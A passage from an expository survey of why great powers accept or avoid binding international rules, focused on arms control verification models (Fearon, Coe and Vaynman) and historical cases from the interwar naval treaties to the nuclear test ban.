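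The deep cuts in missiles and conventional forces that the superpowers agreed from 1987 are awkward cases for Downs and colleagues, because the treaties had no formal provision for punishment. They replied that the treaties may look deeper than they were, because the comparison was with the behaviour of a Soviet political system that was disappearing. This is reasonable for the treaties of the early 1990s, but less convincing for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the two governments signed four years before the Soviet Union collapsed.

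### A long future makes the terms worth fighting over

Cooperation theorists such as Keohane thought it helped agreements if states expected to deal with each other for a long time, since each side then has more to lose from retaliation. Fearon agreed that this makes agreements easier to enforce but argued that it can also make them harder to reach. States must first choose a deal, and there are nearly always several that would favour different sides. The terms are worth more the longer the deal will last, which can make that choice harder to agree on.

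He modelled the negotiation as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out, hoping the other will give in first. Suppose the same two rivals have only two possible versions of a deal. Each version gives one side 3.5 points a year and the other 2.5, and until one side concedes, they both race and each get 2.

The discount rate, r, is how fast a government marks down future points, so a government with a low rate cares a lot about the future. Fearon's condition for enforcement is that the state with the worse terms does not gain by cheating. With these scores, this requires r times the detection delay in years to be at most ln(2/1.5), or about 0.29. His formula gives an average wait of 1/r years before one side concedes.

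| Discount rate per year | Longest detection delay the deal can survive | Average wait for a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | About 9 months | 2.5 years |
| 20% | About 17 months | 5 years |
| 5% | Nearly 6 years | 20 years |

The patient governments in the bottom row could keep almost any deal but might spend twenty years racing before they agreed on one. The impatient governments in the top row settle sooner, but only if each can catch the other cheating within nine months. If they can't, they have no reason to bargain seriously. Fearon expected such governments to discuss how to improve monitoring, sign vague texts for political reasons, or not negotiate.

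The waiting times are the model's worst case. The model also has outcomes in which one side concedes at once, and real negotiators can propose compromises that it leaves out. Delay shrinks when any deal would be much better than none. In one of Fearon's examples, where the better deal was worth only about 20 per cent more than the worse one, governments with a 10 per cent discount rate settled within a year 63 per cent of the time.

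Fearon's main historical evidence comes from the early Cold War. In a 1955 memo, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not keep matching American military output forever, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power without getting enough in return. Dulles knew the arms race was costly and expected the Soviets to back down first. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, by contrast, thought most American officials of the period preferred the race to any agreement they could imagine. The memo fits Fearon's account well, but it can't show which motive was more common. Fearon also admitted that discount rates are very hard to measure, so his most surprising prediction, that patient governments have more of these standoffs, remains largely untested.

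### Strong states have other options

In Fearon's model, the more powerful state is the one that loses less when there is no deal. Suppose one of the rivals is better at racing and gets 2.4 points a year from it instead of 2. An agreement that gives it 2.5 is now hardly worth keeping. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the longest detection delay the agreement can survive drops from nearly six years to about fifteen months. Often, a strong state will reliably keep only the deals that favour it.

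A government that holds out in a multilateral negotiation also risks the others making a deal without it. Fearon notes that France and Germany used this threat against Britain in the 1980s, when the European Community was negotiating its single market. The threat is much weaker against a state whose participation is essential to any useful agreement.

Lloyd Gruber described a further advantage, "go-it-alone power", in *Ruling the World* (2000). A strong state can start an arrangement with a few partners that leaves outsiders worse off than before. Outsiders may then join even though they would have preferred no arrangement at all. Gruber thought Mexico faced this choice after the United States and Canada signed a free trade agreement in 1988. On this account, a strong state can get others to join without restraining itself much, and a weak state's signature doesn't prove that the rule benefits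 that state.

In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), Daniel Drezner argued that governments with the largest markets decide whether common regulations emerge, because foreign companies adapt to their rules anyway. Standards spread when the great powers agree on them, while disagreement leads to either competing standards or "sham" standards that nobody enforces. A great power therefore loses little by accepting a global rule that copies its own law, but it loses a lot by accepting one that copies a rival's.

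These advantages also let strong states seek rules that mostly bind others, as in the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which lets five members keep weapons that it forbids to the rest. Powerful states can also use one set of rules to weaken another. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, describe how the United States and the European Union did this over genetically modified food, each promoting the legal forum that favoured its position. Shaffer and Pollack expect states to seek harder law when they are sure of their interests and can win enough support, and to settle for soft law otherwise. So a government may want full discretion over weapons but strict, enforceable rules on patents.

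The outside-option argument would look wrong if strong states regularly accepted costly limits that they could easily have avoided, with nothing comparable in return.

### Why a leader might bind itself

John Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2001) that a leading state sometimes has good reason to bind itself. A state that has just won a major war is unusually strong but knows that its lead may shrink. Weaker states fear that it will dominate or abandon them. If it accepts limits on its power through institutions, they have less reason to resist it, and it needs to do less to force them to comply. It gives up some freedom, but the institutions may keep working in its favour after its lead has gone.

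Ikenberry's main example is the United States, which built alliances and economic institutions with Western Europe and Japan after 1945. He thought democracies were better at this because outsiders can see how they make decisions and can lobby them, which makes their promises more believable.

Realists can point out that the United States kept considerable discretion even then. It had a veto in the UN Security Council and enough votes to block the International Monetary Fund's most important decisions. In 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold when the commitment became too expensive. But if institutions were only a cover for power, it is harder to explain why American governments spent decades consulting allies and accepting decisions they disliked.

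The argument also depends on which states the leader wants to reassure. Smaller partners may accept its leadership if it restrains itself, but a rival that hopes to overtake it has little reason to lock in the current ranking. A leader that expects its advantage to grow also has little reason to lock it in early.

### The domestic price of a treaty

The explanations so far treat each state as one decision-maker. Robert Putnam's 1988 theory of two-level games adds a second negotiation within each state. A government can only conclude agreements that its legislature, agencies and interest groups will let it carry out. Putnam called the set of acceptable agreements the "win-set". If two countries' win-sets don't overlap, they can't reach a deal, even if both leaders want one.

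A small win-set can also help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that the legislature would reject anything more generous. Fearon gives the example of the Kennedy Round trade talks, where the key concessions came only in May 1967, just before the American president's negotiating authority from Congress was due to expire.

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it, and a president whose party holds 53 seats needs at least 14 votes from the other side. In 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 for the UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities, which drew on existing American law, but this was five votes short of two-thirds.

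Presidents don't always need a two-thirds vote in the Senate to make a binding international agreement. Congress can approve one by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did for the World Trade Organization, and presidents make some binding agreements on their own authority. Governments can also follow a treaty they have not ratified. President Carter stopped seeking the Senate's consent to SALT II after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Guzman and Meyer recount that the Reagan administration later refused to pursue ratification but promised to respect the treaty's limits as long as the Soviet Union did, and both sides respected them for several years.

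The Senate therefore makes American treaties rarer and American promises less certain, since a later president can easily drop a commitment that Congress never approved. But the Senate's role does not explain why China also keeps its freedom of action. China's legislature approves treaties too, but the Communist Party leadership controls the result. Chinese ministries and companies may still resist a rule in private, which is much harder for outsiders to observe.

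### What each explanation predicts

Several of these theories predict that strong states will avoid binding rules, so a refusal alone is weak evidence for any one of them over the others. The table lists an observation that would count against each theory.

| Explanation | What a powerful state should do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Keohane: regimes supply information and cut bargaining costs | Accept rules where dealings are frequent and cheating is easy to detect | States keep refusing clear joint gains under those conditions |
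| Grieco and Mearsheimer: relative gains | Refuse deals that help a rival more, especially in military matters | It knowingly accepts a deal that strengthens its rival more |
| Abbott and Snidal: sovereignty costs and uncertainty | Choose soft law on security and on fast-changing problems | It gives outside bodies wide authority over its security |
| Guzman and Meyer: loss avoidance and delegation | Choose soft law if treaties deter few extra violations, or if it wants to lead later changes | It chooses treaties even where they deter little and the rules will soon need changing |
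| Downs and colleagues: shallow treaties | Comply well with rules that ask little, and demand enforcement for deeper ones | Deep limits last without any threat of punishment |
| Fearon: bargaining over terms | Hold out longest when a deal would last and be enforceable | Long-lasting deals are as quick to reach as short ones |
| Gruber and Drezner: outside options | Act alone or with a few partners, and support rules that copy its own | It accepts costly limits that it could easily have avoided |
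| Ikenberry: self-binding | Accept limits while it leads, if it expects to decline and needs willing partners | It expects to decline, needs partners, and still refuses limits |
| Putnam: two-level bargaining | Sign what domestic groups will approve, and avoid the Senate where it can | Its position stays the same after domestic opposition disappears |

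## Why can inspection worry rivals as much as cheating?

Inspection makes a deal easier for rivals to keep, because each can catch the other cheating sooner. Yet even rivals that want a deal have usually refused each other's inspectors. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to a transparency–security trade-off, in which access that proves compliance can also reveal secrets a rival could exploit. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also sees how the base is laid out and guarded.

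Fear of cheating alone can't explain the lack of arms control, because a state can always remove its rival's doubt by allowing inspections. Coe and Vaynman built a model to work out when inspections are too dangerous to allow.

### The model and the closed deal

In the model, an arming state can try to build a new weapon, and a monitoring state watches it and can respond. (In a second version both states arm and monitor, with similar results.) They are bargaining over disputed issues worth one point per period. Each period goes as follows:

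1. The monitoring state offers a division of the point or starts a conflict, which could be anything from an arms race to a war.
2. The arming state decides whether to admit inspectors, then accepts the offer or rejects it. Rejection also leads to conflict.
3. If it accepts, it decides whether to work secretly on the weapon.
4. If the work succeeds, everyone knows at once, because the arming state wants to bargain with its new strength. If it fails, the monitoring state may still detect the attempt.

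Under a deal, the arming state holds back and gets a more generous share in return. If its rival catches it cheating, both go back to what they would have done without a deal. A closed deal relies only on the monitoring state's own intelligence, while an open deal also needs the arming state's cooperation, such as inspections. A closed deal is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V).

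Some of these letters meant something else in Grieco's formula. Here:

- δ is the value of next period's points relative to this period's.
- λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon.
- τ is the chance of detecting work that has not yet succeeded.
- k is the cost of a period's work.
- S is the surplus, meaning what the two states together save by avoiding arming and conflict.
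- W is what the future is worth to the arming state once it has the weapon.
- V is what the future is worth to it if the deal collapses before then.

The right side is the temptation to cheat, the expected gain from the weapon minus the cost of working on it. The left side is the expected punishment. A cheater can lose at most S, because the monitoring state would rather have no deal than give up more than that for compliance. The cheater loses S if the weapon works or its rival detects the attempt. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum chance of detection needed to deter cheating the transparency requirement.

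In an example with invented numbers, δ is 0.9, so one point per period forever is worth 10 points. Without a deal the two states fight, and the monitoring state ends up with 6.5 points and the arming state with 1.5, so S is 2. The weapon would raise the arming state's value to 9.5, so W − V is 8. If λ and k are both 0.1, the temptation is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 8 = 0.62, and the punishment is 0.18 + 1.62τ. The deal therefore needs a detection chance of about 0.27 per period. With that chance of detection, a state that kept cheating would get its weapon before being caught about 29 per cent of the time, which is just too seldom to make cheating worthwhile.

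The required chance of detection rises quickly if the weapon is easier to build, reaching 0.68 when λ is 0.2. If λ is 0.3, even certain detection isn't enough, because the weapon is too likely to be finished before the monitoring state can react. Coe and Vaynman exclude this case by assuming that periods are short enough that little arming can happen in any one of them. They show that, under this assumption, some level of inspection always makes a deal possible if inspections reveal nothing else of military use. The result is less reassuring for a technology that can advance far before a rival can respond.

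### When inspections strengthen the inspector

Suppose the monitoring state's own intelligence gives it a detection chance of only 0.1. A closed deal is impossible, and the arming state would have to admit inspectors. But what the inspectors see may help the monitoring state in a conflict. If M is what a conflict is worth to the monitoring state once it has that information, an open deal must also satisfy

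1 + δM − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

This is the security requirement. The right side is the total value of lasting peace, and the left side adds up what the states could get by breaking the deal openly. After sharing the current period's point, the monitoring state could attack using its new information, or the arming state could expel the inspectors and start building. If these options together are worth more than peace, no division of the points will keep both states in the deal.

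With the invented numbers, M can be at most about 7.8, so inspections can add no more than 1.3 points to the monitoring state's original 6.5. If each extra 0.1 of detection transfers 0.2 points of conflict value from the arming state to the monitoring state, a deal works at any detection chance between about 0.29 and 0.76. (The minimum is slightly above 0.27 because a stronger inspector will give up less to keep the deal.) If each extra 0.1 transfers 0.8 points instead, the arming state is safe only up to a detection chance of 0.26, but the deal needs at least 0.41, so no deal is possible even though both states would be better off with one. The monitoring state would like to promise not to use what it learns, but it cannot make that promise believable.

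The trade-off is worse for weapons that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, because inspectors must visit more places more often. It is also worse when the same sites hold other secrets. Making nuclear material takes large plants and a long time, but turning it into a bomb is a small job that many military bases could do and disguise as ordinary explosives testing. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not for easy access to military bases.

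An outside body could reduce the problem by inspecting everything and reporting only whether the state complied. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations and to keep everything else secret.

### Iraq

The UN's inspections of Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War failed that test. The inspectors were there to confirm that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. The United States couldn't do this with its own intelligence. It had missed much of the nuclear programme before the war, and it learned about most of the biological programme only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

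Inspectors needed to enter Saddam's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, almost always at sites connected with Saddam's safety. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

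Coe and Vaynman, drawing on the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, are too confident in concluding that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. Their model assumes that both sides know how dangerous inspections are to the arming state, but they acknowledge that American officials were mostly unaware of this danger in Iraq's case. The misreading of Saddam's motives may therefore have mattered as much as the trade-off. The United States also wanted him out of power, and might have gone to war even with proof that he had disarmed.

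### Warships, armies and aircraft between the wars

The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the size, total tonnage and guns of the great powers' large warships, and held down naval competition until the mid-1930s without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so newspapers and spies could follow the work. The British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or checking the size of their guns. A navy might have hidden a little extra tonnage, but not enough to matter.

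The same governments failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces. Conscription could expand an army quickly, and factories that made civilian aircraft could soon make bombers, so France insisted on inspections. Britain refused because its military stores had fallen dangerously low and inspectors would have found out. The minister in charge of the navy worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". Inspections would have exposed the shortage to France, among others, which Britain had promised to help defend against Germany. The United States feared that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

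Coe and Vaynman point to the Allied inspectors who supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War as evidence that inspections could have verified such limits. But the historian Richard Shuster, cited in *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), found that these inspectors often couldn't tell military machinery from civilian. One company produced artillery under the guise of railway work. Germany had lost the war and had to accept repeated surprise visits to its factories. If even those visits missed violations, limits on armies and aircraft might have been unverifiable under any inspections that the victors would have accepted.

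The powers could have made cheating easier to spot by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, at an enormous cost to their economies. Coe and Vaynman mention this option but leave it out of their model.

### Two missile negotiations

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on both superpowers' missiles, bombers and missile defences, with extensive on-site inspections. The Soviet Union refused. Coe and Vaynman found that American officials didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own missile plants either, but saw no other way to check a freeze. SALT I, the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, limited long-range missile forces in 1972 without any inspections. American satellites could by then photograph Soviet silos and submarines reliably. Satellite photographs couldn't be used to count the missiles themselves, so negotiators limited launchers.

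Satellites weren't the only thing that changed between 1964 and 1972. A freeze in 1964 would have locked in a large American lead, but the Soviet Union had mostly closed the gap by 1972, so Grieco's theory of relative gains would also predict a refusal followed by a deal. The switch from missiles to launchers is better evidence for Coe and Vaynman's argument, because it is hard to explain without the limits of satellite photography.

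Satellites alone could not verify the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, because the missiles were small and their launchers could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union rejected them because it saw them as a way for the Americans to study its weapons. American officials then realised they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would have exposed stealth and radar technology to Soviet inspectors. Some called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because the Soviets could have demanded to inspect a cereal factory. The CIA recommended dropping inspections altogether.

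In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the negotiators found a narrower method. One Soviet factory made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had the same first stage but different second stages. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that could measure the second stage through the closed canister. The treaty allowed continuous monitoring at one production site in each country, along with several kinds of inspection elsewhere. American officials knew the Soviets could still hide some violations but expected to catch enough of them.

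Soviet leaders also changed their minds about the danger of inspections. In a 1986 Politburo debate on inspecting conventional forces, the head of the General Staff objected that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political leaders overruled him, having come to believe that the military's secrecy mostly hid its own incompetence.

If the perceived danger can change like this, it would be easy to call the trade-off severe after every failure and mild after every success. For the INF Treaty, there is at least separate evidence, since the scanner revealed less than opening the canister would have, and Politburo accounts and memoirs record the leaders' reassessment.

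Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The trade-off therefore appeared in some very expensive rivalries, but the figure is not an estimate of the spending that it caused or that agreements would have saved. Many Cold War negotiations failed, some for other reasons, and states would have kept large forces even with more treaties.

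### Which technologies are easiest to limit?

Most military technology also has civilian uses, which can make cheating easier to hide. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this is a bigger obstacle to a deal for some technologies than for others, and they measure it by distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert the civilian version to military use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which depends on its range of uses and its cost. A deal needs more monitoring when distinguishability is low, and that monitoring reveals more secrets when integration is high.

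They applied these measures to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms. Some technologies changed over time, so there are 29 episodes in all.

| Technology | Main obstacle | Episodes | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, narrow use | Little | 2: long-range rockets since 1970, space technology before 1970 | Agreements |
| Hard to distinguish, narrow use | Detecting cheating | 6, including nuclear technology, chemical weapons and early rockets | Agreements on narrow activities, often with inspections |
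| Easy to distinguish, wide use | Protecting secrets | 16, including warships, aircraft and artillery | National intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish, wide use (the "dead zone") | Both | 5: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, space technology since 1970 | Almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe offer a different explanation of SALT I, which is that missiles had become easier to distinguish from space rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so a freeze on missiles would have required inspections of both. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. American analysts could easily tell them apart in a 1971 intelligence estimate. This explanation is compatible with the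 one about satellites, since the analysts needed satellite photographs to see the difference, and a single case can't show which mattered more.

Talks on banning **anti-satellite weapons** failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty had banned nuclear weapons in orbit without any inspections, because American officials were confident they could recognise a Soviet bomb in space. But during the 1970s, spacecraft became better at manoeuvring and docking, and a craft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one. Armed forces and companies also came to depend on satellites for many more tasks. The Soviets repeatedly asked for limits on the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that it wasn't a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about American space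 systems.

The Reagan administration also wanted to develop missile defences in space, so it had other reasons to dislike a ban. The talks under President Carter are better evidence, because his official policy was to seek a verifiable ban. The talks stalled over definitions and verification while the two governments completed SALT II, which limited easily recognised missiles.

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear plants are expensive, few and usually isolated, so an inspector learns little there about the rest of a country's armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe think this helps explain why so many states accepted IAEA inspections under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear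 companies, but they did not raise any wider military danger. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

### Exceptions and doubtful grades

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the clearest exception to the dead zone, where Vaynman and Volpe expected technology to prevent agreements. They count the convention as support for their theory because nobody could properly verify it, which is generous given that states did reach an agreement. Its later history fits the theory better. According to a study by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, the United States opposed stronger monitoring of the convention in 1991 mainly to protect its own biological defence programme, even though it had just discovered a huge secret Soviet biological weapons programme.

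Other cases provide little evidence either way. States had no strong reason to limit early firearms and have so far had none to limit hypersonic vehicles. The victors of the world wars simply imposed some controls on the losers. The prediction about the easiest technologies depends on just two episodes.

The grades are also judgements. Vaynman and Volpe published their coding rules and case studies, but someone still has to decide which attributes matter most and turn them into a grade of "high" or "low". Their choice of dates also helps their theory, because dividing the history of rockets at 1970 puts the failed freeze in a harder category than SALT I. The 1971 intelligence estimate independently supports that division, but other researchers might have drawn the line elsewhere.

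They did avoid one way of inflating their results. The 24 technologies leave out components and production tools such as semiconductors and high-performance computers, most of which would have counted as hard to distinguish and widely used. No treaties limit them, but states have rarely had much reason to want any. (Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone.)

### Domestic politics as the main obstacle

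Earlier scholars, including Nancy Gallagher and Allan Krass, knew that fear of spying made verification harder but saw domestic politics as the more important obstacle. In their view, opponents of arms control could always demand more inspection than the other country would accept. Coe and Vaynman reply that this demand would be harmless without the trade-off between transparency and security, because both governments could adopt whatever level of inspection satisfied their most suspicious critics.

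This is a good answer to critics who really are worried about cheating, but others want the weapons. A company that builds missiles, or a military service that operates them, may see the spending as a benefit, while in the model it is only a cost to the state. Coe and Vaynman argue that even people who want nuclear superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible. That argument assumes a rival would accept permanent inferiority in exchange for something else.

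Their own evidence shows other motives. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe for itself, expecting the Soviets to refuse and look bad. A 1963 American government paper listed military exposure as the Soviets' main concern about inspectors, but added that Soviet leaders objected to any independent authority on their territory. The second objection concerns sovereignty, and a scanner that revealed less wouldn't remove it. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, add that the Soviet leadership feared openness would make citizens doubt the system.

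Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives domestic politics a larger role, though as something that can help produce agreements. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, including those victors imposed, and argues that states are more likely to make one when political upheaval in a rival country leaves them unsure how it will behave. A government that is 90 per cent sure its rival would cheat won't bother to negotiate. If a change of leadership reduces that to 50 per cent, a deal becomes worth trying, but only with intrusive monitoring. She calls this path "risking". On the other path, "hedging", states that used to trust each other informally become less certain and put a lightly monitored agreement in writing.

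Vaynman's main example of risking is the INF Treaty. American officials weren't sure whether Gorbachev's government was serious. Moscow memos from late 1986 discussed Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and Republican losses in the midterm elections. Vaynman acknowledges that there are few precise accounts of what Soviet leaders concluded from this. The dates also weaken the Soviet half of the argument, because the Politburo was already overruling its generals on inspections in August 1986, three months before the scandal and the elections. Reagan's troubles may have encouraged the Soviets to finish the deal, but they can't explain why Soviet leaders first became willing to admit inspectors.

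## Which binding arms control rules have great powers accepted?

The great powers have joined some arms control treaties despite the danger that inspectors will also be spies. The United States, Russia and China have all legally given up chemical weapons, and American and Russian officers inspected each other's nuclear bases until 2020. But all three have stayed out of treaties that most of the world accepted. The table shows whom the main agreements bind, or would have bound, and who checks compliance.

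| Agreement | Who is bound | Who checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited test ban (1963) | The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and others that joined | Each state's own intelligence | In force, without France or China |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | All members, but five may keep nuclear weapons | IAEA, in full only for states without the bomb | In force |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | All members equally | An international inspectorate | In force, with all the great powers |
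| Comprehensive test ban (1996) | All members equally | A global sensor network, with inspections later | Not in force |
| Landmine and cluster munition bans (1997, 2008) | All members equally | Mostly the members themselves | In force, without the United States, Russia or China |
| Biological weapons protocol (2001) | All members equally | A new international inspectorate | Rejected by the United States and never adopted |
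| New START (2010) | The United States and Russia | Each other | Expired in February 2026 |

### Three inspections a year or seven

By the end of 1962, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a ban on all nuclear tests for four years. They could detect atmospheric tests from far away, but seismic instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Western governments wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. ADST (2016), an archive of interviews with American diplomats, records their fear that a ban without strict controls would set a bad precedent.

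In a letter to President Kennedy on 19 December 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dropped his complete opposition to inspections and offered up to three a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. The United States had once wanted twenty, but by early 1963 it was asking for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach governments about AI, points out that both sides' numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than figures from seismologists. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Kennedy's own officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed.

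A hypothetical example shows how much the difference between three and seven inspections mattered. Suppose there were 50 tremors a year that nobody could identify from a distance, and 5 of them were secret tests. Inspectors who picked three tremors at random would have a 28 per cent chance of picking at least one test. With seven picks, the chance would be 55 per cent. Real inspectors would have done better by going to the most suspicious places first, but even seven visits could have missed every test. Seismologists could estimate these chances, but their expertise couldn't settle how high a chance was enough.

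On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, and his British colleague that he would allow no inspections and was withdrawing his earlier offer. Harriman wrote in a telegram that there was "obviously no use arguing", as quoted in the U.S. State Department's *338. Editorial Note*. The Western governments then offered, as a first step, a ban that left out underground tests and needed no inspections. The three countries finished the treaty in ten days, and the US Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

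The Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it hardly slowed the arms race. Both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before, and Kennedy had won over his generals by promising a vigorous programme of underground tests. France and China refused to join and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

The four-inspection gap between the two sides was only one obstacle to a complete test ban. Daley notes that they also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, and that many American officials wanted to go on testing. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The Senate did not approve that limit until 1990, after the two governments had agreed that each could measure the other's larger tests on site.

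### Who decides what is adequate?

Gallagher argues in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* that the amount of verification a treaty needs depends on political beliefs about matters such as a rival's intentions and the usefulness of nuclear weapons. In the first decade of the nuclear age, American officials wanted proof that intrusive inspections worked before they would accept any limits. In the early 1960s, the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued for something close to the later "adequate" verification standard, and thought a country could meet it for modest limits using its own intelligence.

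The Reagan administration asked for a higher standard than before, "effective" verification. It believed that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight a nuclear war. American satellites had improved a lot by then, so worse monitoring can't explain the higher standard.

Opponents of a treaty can also use real technical problems to make it look impossible to verify. Around 1959, American physicists worked out that a state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a very large underground cavity. Daley explains that the method was real, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces a cheater would leave. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions that made cheating easiest and treated any remaining chance of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Gallagher adds that opponents often make technical claims that nobody can disprove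 when their real motives are political or parochial.

Gallagher supports arms control, and her argument is more useful for explaining why governments with the same evidence set different standards than for dismissing every technical objection as politics. Some suspicions were right, as the secret Soviet biological weapons programme showed.

Rivals have tried to narrow these disputes by doing technical work together before negotiating. In 1958 Eastern and Western scientists agreed in Geneva on a worldwide network of control posts to detect nuclear tests. Within months the Americans presented new data suggesting that small underground explosions were harder to identify than the scientists had thought, and the Soviets suspected the Americans of backing out of the agreement.

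The Group of Scientific Experts was more successful. Seismologists from both blocs and neutral countries began meeting in Geneva in 1976, twenty years before governments concluded a comprehensive ban. They worked out how to combine data from stations around the world and tested their methods in three large trials. Negotiators later used many of their ideas in the treaty's verification system. Daley considers the group an imperfect model because it took two decades and worked within established arms control institutions. The group also could not decide how much doubt politicians should accept.

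### The comprehensive ban

In 1995 the five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty wanted the others to extend it indefinitely, and as part of the bargain they agreed to finish a comprehensive test ban by 1996. The resulting Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) forbids nuclear explosions of any size and would bind all its members equally.

A monitoring network checks the ground, the oceans and the air for signs of a nuclear test, and more than 90 per cent of its 337 planned facilities are already running. Members could also request an on-site inspection, but 30 of the 51 states on the treaty's executive council would have to approve it. The United States had wanted inspections to be easier to start, and China had wanted them to be harder.

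No such inspection can take place until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by 44 named states with nuclear technology. CTBTO (2026), the organisation that runs the network, counts 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. The treaty still lacks ratification by nine of the 44: the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran, Egypt and North Korea. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position.

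The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 48 senators voted for it and 51 against, and it needed 67 votes to pass. Opponents argued that very small tests could escape detection and that the United States might one day need to test its own weapons to be sure they still worked. Perfect monitoring would have answered the first objection but not the second. Party politics mattered too. The Republican leadership scheduled the vote at short notice, and 62 senators signed a letter asking to postpone it.

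In 2012 the US National Academies concluded that the country was better able than ever to detect secret tests and maintain its weapons without testing. No president has asked the Senate to vote again. This suggests that technical doubts were not the main obstacle, or at least that removing some of them was not enough.

The dispute over small tests has since become more serious. American officials say that in June 2020 China set off a nuclear explosion equivalent to about 10 tons of TNT, less than a thousandth of the Hiroshima bomb. China denies this. At the UN in October 2026, American officials called the norm against testing an illusion "created by an unverifiable treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). The next day, Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA*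 (2026) reported a Chinese official as replying that nobody could challenge the consensus against testing. However, China has not ratified the treaty either.

Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, finds the seismic data on the 2020 event inconclusive. In his speech *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026), he blamed this on the lack of short-notice inspections, which the holdouts have prevented by not ratifying the treaty. An inspection might not have settled this case, since a 10-ton explosion leaves few traces and 30 states would have had to vote for the inspection. But the United States has helped keep the treaty's strongest verification tool out of use, which weakens its complaint that the treaty is unverifiable.

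Both countries still benefit from the ban. In this century only North Korea has openly tested nuclear weapons. That restraint now looks less secure, because in late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). CNN reported in October 2026 that the United States had discussed with China mutual visits to test sites, and that China had proposed visits to weapons laboratories. Chinese officials denied making the proposal.

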